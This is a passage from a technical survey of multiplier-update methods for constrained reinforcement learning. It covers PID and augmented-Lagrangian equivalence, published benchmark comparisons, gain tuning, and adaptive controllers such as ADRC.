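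Dual restarts, which reset a multiplier to zero as soon as its constraint is satisfied, did about as well as νPI. They suit sparsity constraints because the density is known exactly. In reinforcement learning, constraint costs are estimated from sampled episodes, so a single batch with unusually low costs could remove the whole penalty.

νPI did poorly at the 10 per cent limit. Its test accuracy averaged 42.8 per cent and varied widely between runs, while dual restarts reached 73.1 per cent.

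With a single density limit of 50 per cent for the whole network, the final density rose steadily with K_P and eventually exceeded the limit. The network ended 17 points under the limit at K_P = 0, 3.3 points under at K_P = 4, and 3.6 points over at K_P = 24, so a very large gain violates the constraint. The proportional term acts only while the constraint is violated, and K_I was 0.0008, probably too small for the integral term to take over before training ended. Adam's step size had no such steady effect, which makes it harder to tune.

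Based on these results, Sohrabi and colleagues suggest fixing K_P at a large value first, then trying a grid of K_I values around a step size that works for gradient ascent. In the 2020 sweeps, a proportional term widened the range of K_I that gave steady cost and good return, which supports this order. But the advice comes mostly from problems where the constraint is measured exactly. Cost in reinforcement learning is noisy, so a large K_P usually needs smoothing, which makes the smoothing coefficient ν a third setting to tune.

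### The augmented Lagrangian is PI control

Hestenes and Powell each proposed the augmented Lagrangian in 1969. It adds a quadratic penalty to the ordinary Lagrangian:

L_c = f + μg + (c/2)g².

As before, f is the objective and g is the error. The multiplier is now μ, and c is the strength of the penalty. Moving x downhill and μ uphill gives

ẋ = −∇f − (μ + cg)∇g

μ̇ = αg.

Let λ = μ + cg. The first equation becomes ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g, which is how x moves under an ordinary multiplier λ. Since μ is its starting value plus α times the accumulated error, λ is an integral term plus c times the current error, which is PI control with K_P = c. The two methods move x along the same path and differ only in whether the proportional term is part of the multiplier or the objective.

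Stooke and colleagues noticed that the penalty method has a similar damping effect, but they presented PI control as avoiding two complications. One was that the penalty changes the equation for x, while PI control does not. However, the penalty only changes the coefficient of ∇g from μ to μ + cg, and PI control applies the same coefficient.

The other complication was an extra term in the damping matrix, cg∇²g, which can reduce the damping. Stooke and colleagues wrote the penalty method's matrix as

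∇²f + μ∇²g + c∇g∇gᵀ + cg∇²g.

The two terms containing ∇²g add up to (μ + cg)∇²g, which equals λ∇²g because λ already includes cg. The matrix is therefore ∇²f + λ∇²g + c∇g∇gᵀ, the same one derived for PI control.

The claim that the proportional term can only add friction therefore holds only for a given λ, because the term also changes λ. If g = x² − 1 and x = 0.5, c∇g∇gᵀ adds c to the friction, while cg∇²g subtracts 1.5c. This reduction disappears close to the limit, where g is near zero.

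Centorrino and colleagues proved this correspondence in continuous time and extended it to the derivative term. Full PID control is gradient descent on the same augmented Lagrangian, but the inverse of the mass matrix B in the oscillator equations shortens steps in directions that change the constraint. As K_D grows without bound, x can move only in directions that leave the constraint value unchanged, so a violation would never shrink. This fits the 2020 tests, where a derivative term made cost approach its limit more slowly.

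For inequality constraints, Centorrino and colleagues' *SPPID* uses λ = max(0, ξ + K_P g). Here ξ is now the stored integral, which changes at the rate k(λ − ξ). While λ is positive, λ − ξ equals K_P g, so the effective integral gain is k times K_P. Raising K_P therefore also raises the integral gain unless the designer lowers k.

### What the equivalence adds on convergence

Real training moves in discrete steps. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved that the equivalence holds there too for equality constraints. At each iteration of the augmented method, x takes one gradient step with the multiplier λ_{t+1} = μ_t + cg_t. Then μ increases by K_I times the new error. Subtracting consecutive values gives

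λ_{t+1} − λ_t = K_I g_t + c(g_t − g_{t−1}),

which is the νPI step with ν = 0 and K_P = c. If the starting values match, x passes through the same points in both methods. This holds even if Adam updates x, because Adam receives the same gradients either way. The proof also links the two older techniques, since the classic augmented Lagrangian update has c = K_I, which makes it the optimistic gradient method.

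Convergence results for the augmented Lagrangian can therefore apply to PI control. The most important of these results concerns solutions that the plain update cannot reach. Suppose the objective in the worked example is f = −0.1x², so that each extra unit of cost brings more reward than the last. The correct multiplier at x = 1 is still 0.2, but the friction is −0.2, so the plain update's swings grow. Any K_P above 0.2 makes the friction positive, so x can settle at the limit.

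Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien proved a general version of this. Under standard regularity conditions, PI control with a large enough K_P and small enough step sizes converges from a nearby starting point to any strict local solution, meaning a point with a better objective value than every other nearby point that satisfies the constraint. Convergence is linear, so the remaining distance shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each iteration. The required K_P depends on the solution, which is unknown before training.

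For a convex objective with linear equality constraints and a unique solution, they proved linear convergence from any starting point. Unlike the exponential convergence result described earlier, this result does not require the objective to be strongly convex. In *Proximal Gradient Dynamics and Feedback Control for Equality-Constrained Composite Optimization*, Centorrino, Rossi and colleagues (2025) give a continuous-time result for objectives with an added regularization term. Their bound on the distance to the solution falls linearly at first and then exponentially.

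The guarantees are weaker for inequality constraints such as a cost limit. PI control and the augmented Lagrangian clip at different points, so their paths differ, although they have the same stable solutions. Convergence from every starting point remains unproved for these constraints.

The theory also confirms the trade-off in choosing K_P. Oscillation near a solution disappears above some finite K_P, but raising K_P further makes the problem badly conditioned, which can slow convergence. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest setting K_P with a schedule from the augmented Lagrangian literature. In a one-variable test, they doubled K_P after each step that failed to reduce the violation by at least 1 per cent, until the violation was small. This reduced the multiplier's overshoot, and x reached the constraint without crossing it.

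### Where the equivalence fails in reinforcement learning

The proof allows only one gradient step on x between multiplier updates. With more steps, PI control and the augmented Lagrangian match only on the first. Suppose c = K_P = 0.1 and the error is 35 when the policy update begins. If the first few steps cut the error to 15, the augmented Lagrangian's multiplier falls by 2.0 during those steps, while the PI multiplier stays fixed until the next iteration. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian when taking several steps between multiplier updates.

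PPO is in this situation because it makes several passes over each batch under the same λ, and the 2020 controller also smoothed the error. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien still write that their analysis gives a rigorous basis for the damping that Stooke and colleagues observed. That claim is stronger than the conditions of their analysis allow, although the same mechanism is probably at work.

The augmented Lagrangian is harder to use directly in reinforcement learning, because the agent cannot measure its new episode cost after every gradient step without collecting more experience, so it needs an estimate. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates for a stricter problem, in which the agent must stay safe from every starting state and not only on average. A neural network supplies a separate multiplier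 for each state, and a quadratic penalty on the estimated violation responds before the multipliers have adjusted. In the paper's experiments, the method beat other safe reinforcement learning algorithms on both safety and return.

Zhang and colleagues chose the augmented Lagrangian partly because they consider the PID method to lack theoretical guarantees. Unsmoothed PI control with single gradient steps now has such guarantees, but the full PID rule with PPO still does not. The penalty in Zhang and colleagues' method also acts as a proportional term, and the same coefficient scales the multiplier update, as in the optimistic gradient method.

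## Independent comparisons and the work of tuning the gains

Independent comparisons of the PID rule disagree. In HASARD, the benchmark with image input, PPO with the PID rule performed best most often. Three other groups compared the rule with a plain Lagrangian update and found no reliable advantage. But each group reported results for at most one setting of the gains, and one chose gains so small that the proportional term had almost no effect. Their results are weak evidence against the rule, but they show how easily poorly chosen gains can hide its benefits.

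### Sauté RL and a limit that hardly mattered

A limit on average cost allows a few very unsafe episodes among many harmless ones. To prevent this, *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining part of the episode's cost allowance to what the agent observes, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the allowance is used up. The agent can then learn to stay within its allowance in every episode.

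One of their baselines was a PID Lagrangian method with K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.1, which they compared with TRPO-Lagrangian on three tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm has to avoid an unsafe region. Point Goal and Car Goal are simplified Safety Gym tasks with a fixed danger zone near the goal. The table gives the mean cost per episode, with the 99 per cent quantile in brackets. One episode in a hundred exceeded that quantile.

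| Task | TRPO without a constraint | TRPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 18.15 (19.36) | 6.44 (14.85) | 5.68 (10.94) |
| Point Goal | 16.18 (55.08) | 19.21 (55.05) | 18.24 (59.78) |
| Car Goal | 19.88 (68.02) | 16.65 (64.07) | 13.72 (83.00) |

The two Lagrangian methods earned almost identical returns in each task. Sootla and colleagues found that the PID rule made training somewhat more stable, but even after a lot of tuning they saw no significant difference in performance.

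The two Safety Gym tasks could hardly have shown a difference between ways of updating the multiplier. Sootla and colleagues set the cost limit at about the average cost of an unconstrained TRPO agent. In Point Goal, the limit was 20 and the unconstrained agent averaged 16. An agent that already meets its limit needs a multiplier near zero, so the update method makes little difference. Both Lagrangian agents in Point Goal had a higher average cost than the unconstrained one.

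The cost limit did matter in Reacher, where it was 10 and the unconstrained agent's cost averaged 18. The PID method had a lower mean cost and a lower 99 per cent cost quantile than TRPO-Lagrangian, and its return varied less (a standard deviation of 0.13 against 0.44). However, none of the Lagrangian methods converged, so this is only weak evidence in the PID method's favour.

The Car Goal results show why Sootla and colleagues wanted a different method. The PID agent had the lower mean cost, 13.72 against 16.65, but its worst episodes were worse, with a 99 per cent quantile of 83 against 64. That gap may be chance, because few episodes determine the quantile. Even so, the controller receives only the average cost, so no choice of gains makes it respond to rare bad episodes. The Sauté agent's 99 per cent quantile was zero in both Safety Gym tasks.

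### One PI setting against gradient ascent

Spoor and colleagues tested the PID rule more directly. The first version of their study, from October 2025, covers four level 1 tasks with the Point robot and a cost limit of 25. They used OmniSafe to compare the plain update with PI control at K_P = K_I = 0.0001. The table gives the best return of any policy that met the limit, and the share of training steps that violated the limit after the agent first reached it.

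| Task | Best return, plain | Best return, PI | Time in violation, plain | Time in violation, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal1 | 18.76 | none | 47.3% | none |
| Button1 | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push1 | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

PI control did better in Circle1 and Push1 and worse in Button1. In Goal1 its cost never fell to the limit. The multiplier moved more smoothly under PI control in every task, but cost was unstable near the limit with both methods. Spoor and colleagues concluded that PID control reduces oscillation but needs careful tuning, and that it shifts the stability problem instead of solving it.

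The March 2026 revision extends the comparison to eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and two cost limits, with ten runs per setting. Again, neither method was consistently better. The most striking failure was the PI agent's in PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, where its average cost was 27.47, compared with 9.06 for the plain update.

The gains explain this failure better than the rule does. With K_P = 0.0001, a violation of 20 unsafe steps adds 0.002 to λ. Spoor and colleagues found that the best fixed multiplier for PointGoal1 at this limit was 4.67, more than two thousand times that increase. The 2020 sweep used K_P values of 0.25 and 1. Even if those runs divided every cost by ten before the controller used it, the smaller value would still have had 250 times the effect of K_P = 0.0001.

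The integral term was almost as weak. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, an unconstrained PPO agent had an average cost of about 48 in PointGoal1, 38 above a limit of 10. With K_I = 0.0001, an error of 38 adds 0.0038 to λ at each update. Even if the error stayed at 38, λ would take over 1,200 updates to reach 4.67, or about 25 million steps at 20,000 steps per update. It would take longer in practice because the error shrinks as the penalty grows. The PI agent in PointGoal1 had probably not yet built up the penalty it needed.

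The other results fit this explanation. In their search for the best fixed multiplier in each task, Spoor and colleagues tried values up to 2 in Circle1 and 3 in Push1, but up to 7.5 in Goal1 and 8 in Button1. PI control did well in Circle1 and Push1, which seem to need a small multiplier that even a very slow controller can reach, and did poorly in Goal1 and Button1.

The smooth multiplier curves are therefore not evidence of damping. With equal gains, the proportional term contributes no more than one update of the integral term, and smoothing the error delays that contribution. After a hundred updates at the same violation, the integral term is a hundred times larger than the proportional term. Spoor and colleagues in effect compared a slow integral controller with a fast one, and a slow one gives a smooth λ even without a proportional term. They also tried only one PI setting, so their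 experiments show that a poor setting can fail badly but not how sensitive the method is to its gains.

### How fast was the plain update?

The speed of the baseline is harder to work out because Spoor and colleagues do not name the optimizer for its multiplier. They give a learning rate of 0.035 and write the rule as plain gradient ascent. If they used the rule exactly as written, an error of 38 adds 1.33 to λ per update, and λ reaches 4.67 in four updates. If they used Adam, λ rises by about 0.035 per update whatever the size of the violation, and takes about 130 updates to reach 4.67.

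Adam is more likely, because SafePO, from the same developers as OmniSafe, uses 0.035 as Adam's learning rate for its plain update. Jumps of 1.33 per update would also probably have made the multiplier much more erratic, but the plain update matched the return of the best fixed multiplier in two tasks and exceeded it in the other two.

In that case, the baseline's rate of 0.035 and the PI controller's K_I of 0.0001 are in different units. At a violation of 20, the baseline would move λ about 17 times as far as the integral term does, and Adam's momentum would also encourage it to overshoot. A fair test would run both methods over the same range of speeds, measured by the number of updates each takes to reach a given penalty.

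### Whether violations during training matter

Two of the measures in the first version also favour one method or the other. The time in violation leaves out the period before an agent first reaches the limit, even if that is half the run, so the 2.2 per cent for PI control in Push1 may understate its violations. The best return favours agents whose cost swings widely, because they produce many different policies, and one of these may combine a high return with a measured cost that happens to be under the limit.

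Spoor and colleagues defend this measure with an argument against the purpose of the PID rule. They point out that Lagrangian methods only approach the limit over time, so perhaps nobody should expect them to be safe during training. The designer could save policies throughout training and deploy the best one that met the limit.

Choosing a policy from among the training updates is reasonable if all the training happens in a simulator and the designer tests the chosen policy again on fresh episodes. Without the second test, the choice favours policies whose measured cost was low by chance, because each update's cost estimate comes from only about 20 episodes. The argument fails for a robot that learns in a real factory, the case Stooke and colleagues had in mind. A designer who trains in simulation therefore has less reason to spend time tuning gains.

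Spoor and colleagues also found that reacting late may have an advantage. In Button1 and Push1, the plain update achieved a higher return than the best fixed multiplier. It let the agent pursue reward first and then brought the cost down, while the fixed penalty made the agent cautious from the start. If this holds more widely, a controller that responds at the first violation could reduce the final return. They did not test this with a strong proportional term.

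### Better on speed tasks, worse at navigation

The latest of the three comparisons comes from Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*. Their method keeps the plain update for λ but strengthens the penalty while the agent is over its limit. During a violation, the policy update uses

λ + αg/‖∇g‖²

as its multiplier, where g is the error, ∇g is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. This is a proportional term that acts only during violations, and the algorithm recomputes its gain at every round. If a small change in the policy alters the cost a lot, the gradient is long and the correction is gentle. If cost barely responds, the correction is strong.

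Belouadah and colleagues compared the method with eleven others, including PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID, in OmniSafe. They used five speed tasks and four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with a constraint limit of 25 and five runs of 10 million steps per setting. The table compares the two Lagrangian baselines over the last 100 rounds of training.

| Task | Return, PPO-Lagrangian | Return, CPPO-PID | Cost, PPO-Lagrangian | Cost, CPPO-PID |
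|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 | 3,190 | 24.3 | 25.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,415 | 6,417 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 | 2,798 | 24.6 | 24.2 |
| Hopper | 607 | 1,579 | 22.6 | 21.4 |
| Swimmer | 64 | 67 | 30.5 | 24.7 |
| PointGoal | 21.8 | 6.4 | 22.0 | 25.1 |
| PointButton | 9.1 | 1.4 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 | 6.2 | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| CarButton | 0.5 | −1.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 |

In the speed tasks, the PID rule did at least as well as the plain update, and clearly better in HalfCheetah and Hopper. In the navigation tasks, its return was less than a third of the plain update's, and in CarButton it was negative. Averaging over all nine tasks would make the two methods look similar and hide this difference between task types, which is the most interesting result.

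The scores that Ji and colleagues published for SafePO show a similar split. CPPO-PID earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in four of the six speed tasks but in only six of the 20 navigation tasks. It earned less reward in all nine Goal, Button and Push tasks for the Point, Car and Racecar robots.

Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long each method took to get back under the limit after a violation. CPPO-PID recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian in seven of the nine tasks, taking about 9 rounds against 26 in HalfCheetah and 9 against 14 in Ant. These recovery times are the best independent evidence that the PID rule works as designed.

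However, CPPO-PID also had more violations in seven of the nine tasks, which may not be a fault. If a controller holds the average cost exactly at the limit, noise alone will push the measured cost over it in about half of all rounds, usually by a tiny amount. An oscillating agent spends long periods far above the limit, but also long periods far below it, where it has no violations. Costs of 26 and 60 each count as one violation, but the cost figure of merit distinguishes between them.

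### Why navigation might be harder

Noise is one plausible reason for the poor navigation scores. Episode costs vary little in the speed tasks, which involve little randomness, but the layout in the navigation tasks changes every episode. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, the average of 20 episodes has a standard deviation of about 9. At K_P = 0.1, this noise alone moves an unsmoothed λ by about 0.9 between updates. The 2020 smoothing reduces this to about 0.14.

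An early penalty is another possible reason, given what Spoor and colleagues found about fixed multipliers. A robot that is penalized heavily for its first mistakes may never learn to reach the goal.

Neither can be the full explanation, because APPO, an augmented Lagrangian version of PPO in the same table, also has a proportional term and did well. It earned rewards of 23.1 in PointGoal, 26.0 in CarGoal and 9.0 in PointButton, with costs at most about 0.2 above the limit, while CPPO-PID earned 6.4, 6.2 and 1.4. A proportional response to violations is therefore not harmful in itself in these tasks.

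This leaves the particular gains and implementation as the main possible explanations. Belouadah and colleagues do not list K_P, K_I or K_D. Their table of training settings gives CPPO-PID a multiplier learning rate of 0.035, a setting that the PID rule does not have. For their own method, they chose α separately for each family of tasks, 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for speed. Readers can't check whether CPPO-PID had one set of gains for both families, which would have made the comparison uneven.

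### How much there is to tune

The plain update has two settings, a starting value and a learning rate. Spoor and colleagues list eight for CPPO-PID: three gains, two smoothing weights, the delay for the derivative term, the starting value and the cap on λ. Most of these can keep their usual values, but the smoothing and the gains interact, so changing one can make the others wrong.

Searching over all three gains takes many runs. The 2020 sweep of 15 combinations of K_P and K_I took 60 runs per task, and testing three values of K_D as well would raise that to 180. Even an agent that stays exactly at a limit of 25 takes 250,000 unsafe steps in a run of 10 million, so a search of 60 runs would include 15 million unsafe steps. On a physical robot, that would defeat the purpose of a safe method. The search therefore has to happen in simulation, and the gains it finds may not suit the real machine.

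The training curves give some clues about which setting is wrong. The table lists the patterns that the equations predict and those seen in the 2020 runs and later comparisons.

| What the curves show | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cost stays above the limit while λ climbs slowly and smoothly | K_P and K_I are too small | Raise both |
| Cost and λ move in long waves, with λ peaking after cost | K_P is too small for K_I | Raise K_P |
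| λ jumps at every update with no trend in cost | K_P, K_I or K_D is amplifying noise | Smooth more, or lower the gain |
| Cost lands on opposite sides of the limit at successive updates | K_P is too large for the time between updates | Lower K_P, or update λ more often |
| Cost stays far below the limit and λ is slow to fall | The stored sum grew too large | Lower K_I, or cap the sum |

Collecting more episodes per update also reduces noise, but halving the noise takes four times as many episodes. With a fixed budget of 10 million steps, going from 20 to 80 episodes per update cuts the number of λ adjustments from 500 to 125.

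### Why gains do not transfer between tasks

The appropriate gains depend more strongly on the units of cost than on those of reward. If a designer changes the cost of an unsafe step from 1 to 10 and the limit from 25 to 250, the task stays the same but the error becomes ten times as large. The same gains then produce a λ ten times as large, which multiplies a cost that is also ten times as large, so the penalty for each unsafe step becomes 100 times as large. Restoring the original behaviour requires dividing all three gains by 100, unless the software rescales costs elsewhere. A tenfold change in reward requires only a tenfold correction.

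The gains also depend on episode length. With episodes of 100 steps instead of 1,000 and a limit of 2.5 instead of 25, the errors are a tenth as large, so the gains have to be ten times larger.

A strict limit also makes the stored sum slow to shrink after violations, because cost cannot fall below zero. The error can never be lower than −25 with a limit of 25, or −10 with a limit of 10, while violations have no such bound, so the sum can grow much faster than it shrinks. Suppose K_I is 0.01 and the integral term has risen 2 above the value the agent needs. At a limit of 25 it takes at least eight updates to come down, and at a limit of 10 it takes at least 20, during which the agent avoids all cost and probably earns little reward. At a limit of zero the sum can never shrink. The proportional term still falls as soon as cost does, so under a strict limit it makes sense to rely more on K_P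 and less on K_I.

The required multiplier also differs from task to task. In the first version of their study, Spoor and colleagues found that it rose from Circle1 through Goal1 to Button1, then fell in Push1, which they considered the hardest of the four. They concluded that a task's difficulty does not predict its multiplier. Balancing the scales of reward and cost would probably reduce these differences, but the first version did not do this.

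### A practical order

A designer can avoid some of the search with a little arithmetic. The steps below use PointGoal1 with a limit of 10 as an example.

1. Train an agent without any penalty. If its cost is close to the limit, as in Sauté RL's Safety Gym tasks, the choice of controller hardly matters. If it isn't, the run shows how large the early violations will be, here about 38.
2. Find the rough size of the multiplier from a run with the plain update. The value at which λ settles is good enough. Here it is about 4.7.
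3. Choose a K_P that makes a typical violation produce a substantial part of that multiplier. If a violation of 20 should add about half of it, K_P is roughly 0.1.
4. Choose a K_I that lets the integral term build up the full multiplier in a reasonable time. If the violation falls steadily from 38 to zero over 100 updates, the errors add up to about 1,900, and K_I has to be about 0.0025. Then try a few values on either side.
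5. Add smoothing if λ follows the noise, and check whether K_P now has to be larger.
6. Leave K_D at zero unless cost still overshoots, for example after an increase in the limit.

These values of K_P and K_I are about 1,000 times and 25 times larger, respectively, than those Spoor and colleagues used. K_P matches the value in Sauté RL, and K_I lies within the range of 0.001 to 0.01 that worked best in the 2020 sweep, although the cost scaling in those runs makes the match less close than it appears.

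Some steps have better support than others. Choosing K_P before K_I follows the advice of Sohrabi and colleagues, which the 2020 sweep supports. K_D is left until last mainly because it is sensitive to noise and has had little testing. The arithmetic in steps 3 and 4 follows directly from the PID rule, but the targets of half the multiplier and 100 updates are rules of thumb. None of the three groups reported testing a procedure like this one. A designer should give the plain update the same number of trial runs before deciding that the PID rule is better.

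## Controllers built to replace fixed PID gains

Gains that suit one task or one stage of training may not suit the next, and extra constraints make this worse. *LOCU* (2026), a paper on training agents under several cost limits at once, reports that PPO with PID gains similar to those in the 2020 experiments kept cost fairly steady near the limits only when K_I was in a narrow range around 0.001. Since 2022, several groups have changed the controller itself instead of looking for better fixed gains.

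### Changing what the integral stores

If the first policy is very unsafe, the sum of errors grows quickly and then takes a long time to shrink. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had this problem with a tight limit, and the ordinary PID rule did not cure the oscillation in their algorithm. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, therefore replaced the sum with a weighted average of past errors:

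I ← I + w(Δ − I), with w between 0 and 1.

Suppose the error is 60 for 50 iterations and K_I is 0.01. The ordinary sum reaches 3,000 and contributes 30 to λ. With w = 0.05, the average reaches about 55 and contributes 0.55. If cost then drops to 10 below the limit, the sum takes 300 iterations to return to zero, while the average takes about 37.

The weighted average doesn't integrate the violation, so a steady violation can remain, as under proportional control alone. With K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, an agent that needs λ = 0.5 settles about 4.5 unsafe steps above the limit. The published pseudocode also clips the change in I at zero instead of clipping I, so I can rise but never fall. The experiments don't show how much the weighted average helped, because the method also changed the critics and the way the agent explores, and none of the baselines used a PID rule.

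*Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) presents a method that limits the stored value without losing the lasting penalty. It computes the penalty λ from the stored value and the current error, clips λ at zero, and then moves the stored value part of the way towards λ. For example, if the stored value is 0.5, the proportional gain is 0.1 and cost is 15 below the limit, λ is clipped to zero and the stored value shrinks towards zero without passing it. When cost is at the limit, λ equals the stored value, which therefore stays the same. Centorrino and colleagues use the same feedback in their controller for inequality constraints.

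### Changing gains and learning rates during training

The multiplier also affects how large a step the policy can safely take. In *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated car with λ fixed at 1 and then at 5. A policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 at λ = 1 but worse at λ = 5. They attribute this to the gradient of J − λJ_C, which can change faster when λ is large, making a long step more likely to overshoot.

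They therefore tied the policy's learning rate η to the multiplier in two alternative ways:

η = 0.001/(λ + 3) or η = 0.015/(λ + 6)².

As λ rises from 0 to 5, the first formula lowers the policy's learning rate from 0.00033 to 0.000125, and the second lowers it from 0.00042 to 0.00012. The multiplier still follows the PID rule with FSRL's default gains. In four tasks with a cost limit of 10, these rates beat every constant rate in two tasks and roughly matched the best constant rate in the other two. When Chen and colleagues scaled the rates by factors from 0.2 to 4 in one task, the standard deviation of the average return was about 15 for both formulas and 41 for constant rates. Some of the instability that designers attribute to the gains may therefore come from the policy's step size.

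*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* changes the gains themselves. It starts from a policy trained on recorded data, for which there is no good starting multiplier. In one task, offline training ended with λ at about 1,500, whereas online training needed about 0.65. The controller has to find the right value quickly and then become gentler near the limit. If c̄ is the recent average cost, each update changes the proportional gain by

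K_P ← K_P(1 + α(c̄ − d)/c̄),

and K_I follows the same rule with its own coefficient. Both gains must stay between a tenth of and ten times their starting values. K_D increases with the recent variation in cost and never decreases.

This rule lowers the gains much faster than it raises them. With a limit of 20 and an illustrative α of 0.1, K_P grows by 5 per cent per update when the average cost is 40. When the average cost is 1, the factor in brackets is −0.9, so K_P drops straight to its lower bound. Returning to its starting value would then take about 47 updates at a cost of 40. A period of very safe behaviour could therefore leave the controller with low gains just before a sudden rise in cost.

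In the paper's ablation, fixed gains kept average cost close to the limit, but individual costs often went far above it. Adaptive gains, using the same settings in every task, made cost steadier. The main experiments give little evidence about the controller because all the baselines used it too.

*Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the PID formula with model predictive control. It treats the policy's weights as the state of a system, gradient descent as the system's dynamics and λ as the control input. At each update, the controller predicts the effect of several future values of λ, applies the first and repeats the calculation at the next update. Compared with the PID method, it enlarged the feasible region, where the policy can stay safe, by up to 7.2 per cent with a similar average reward. Its weakness is that it needs a good prediction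 of how the next policy updates will change cost.

### ADRC: a moving target and an estimated disturbance

The most extensively tested redesign comes from *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on OmniSafe. The method uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which Jingqing Han introduced in 1998. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions ADRC-style updates alongside the PID method.

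ADRC replaces the fixed limit with a target r that starts at the agent's current cost and moves smoothly to d. If cost is steady at J₀ when the controller starts, the target is

r(t) = d + (J₀ − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct),

where c sets the speed. With c = 0.1, a limit of 25 and a starting cost of 60, the target is 51 after ten updates, 39 after 20 and 32 after 30. An agent that starts above the limit gets time to improve. An agent that starts below it faces a stricter target than the limit. From a starting cost of 5, the target is only 10 after ten updates, so an agent whose cost has already reached 20 gets a penalty.

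The other part is an observer, which keeps a running estimate of a disturbance f that the controller cannot measure. ADRC models the second derivative of cost as f − λ, where λ is the penalty and f covers everything else that affects cost, including the agent's pursuit of reward, noise and changes in the policy. An accurate estimate of f would let the controller cancel it.

This model has the wrong sign in the main text. The acceleration is written as f + u and the control u is set equal to λ, so a heavier penalty would raise cost. For the method to work, λ must equal −u, as it does in the paper's appendix.

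### The final law is a PID rule

Let e = J_C − r be the distance from the moving target, and let f̂ be the observer's estimate of f. The controller sets

λ = k₁e + k₂ė + f̂ − r̈,

where k₁ and k₂ are chosen gains. If f̂ were exact, this would leave ë + k₂ė + k₁e = 0, the equation of a damped spring.

The observer moves its estimate towards the true disturbance at speed ω, so the estimate changes at the rate ω(f − f̂). The model gives f = J̈_C + λ. Substituting this and the formula for λ turns the rate into ω(ë + k₂ė + k₁e). Adding it up over time gives f̂ = ω(ė + k₂e + k₁∫e dt), and therefore

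λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)e + ωk₁∫e dt + (k₂ + ω)ė − r̈.

This is a PID rule applied to the distance from the moving target, with a small correction for the target's acceleration. The gains are K_P = k₁ + ωk₂, K_I = ωk₁ and K_D = k₂ + ω, so a faster observer (larger ω) raises all three.

With a fixed target and a constant ω, ADRC is a special case of PID control, although the paper presents PID control as a special case of ADRC. Positive ADRC settings always give K_P × K_D greater than K_I, which is the condition for a PID controller to be stable in this model without other damping. ADRC's formula therefore can't produce the PID baseline's gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, which don't meet that condition. The baseline may still be stable in practice, because real training has some damping of its own and the baseline's ten-update delay strengthens its derivative term.

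With the default k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.01, ω = 1 gives K_P = 0.11, K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 1.01. The integral gain is ten times the baseline's and the derivative gain about 100 times. The algorithm sets ω automatically, above a lower bound that it estimates from changes in cost. Noise can push this bound very high. For successive costs of 30, 34, 31 and 32, ω must be above 350. Smoothing has limited effect because the bound depends on a ratio of cost changes, and smoothing shrinks both the numerator and the denominator. The settings table gives no value for ω, so readers can't tell what gains the runs used.

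The theory doesn't explain the results well either. With the default k₁ and k₂, the spring equation has a damping ratio of only 0.016, so each swing is 95 per cent as large as the one before, even if the observer is perfect. The paper also proves that the observer estimates f more accurately than the same controller's integral term does alone. The paper calls that term "integral control", but the theorem doesn't compare ADRC with the plain update or a PID rule.

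### Violation rates in OmniSafe

The experiments covered three robots (Ant, Car and Racecar) and four tasks (Goal, Button, Push and Circle). Each combination had five runs of 4 million steps with a cost limit of 25. The violation rate is the percentage of training episodes whose cost exceeded the limit. The table omits three Ant tasks in which hardly any episode exceeded the limit under PPO or TRPO.

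| Task | PPO, plain | PPO, PID | PPO, ADRC | TRPO, plain | TRPO, PID | TRPO, ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle | 14 | 11 | 0 | 21 | 18 | 0 |
| CarButton | 90 | 85 | 50 | 74 | 69 | 53 |
| CarCircle | 47 | 53 | 21 | 40 | 41 | 18 |
| CarGoal | 65 | 62 | 35 | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| CarPush | 68 | 62 | 42 | 48 | 40 | 35 |
| RacecarButton | 97 | 97 | 81 | 87 | 87 | 80 |
| RacecarCircle | 58 | 57 | 40 | 51 | 38 | 24 |
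| RacecarGoal | 81 | 72 | 47 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| RacecarPush | 58 | 71 | 47 | 51 | 40 | 26 |

ADRC had the lowest rate in every row for both algorithms. The rates often varied by about 20 points between PPO runs, so a single row is weak evidence, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

ADRC's advantage was smaller with the off-policy algorithms DDPG and TD3. ADRC had the lowest rate in nine of 16 comparisons on the Car and Racecar tasks, the PID rule in five and the plain update in two. With DDPG on RacecarGoal, the rates were 71.44 per cent for the plain update, 72.05 for PID and 68.41 for ADRC.

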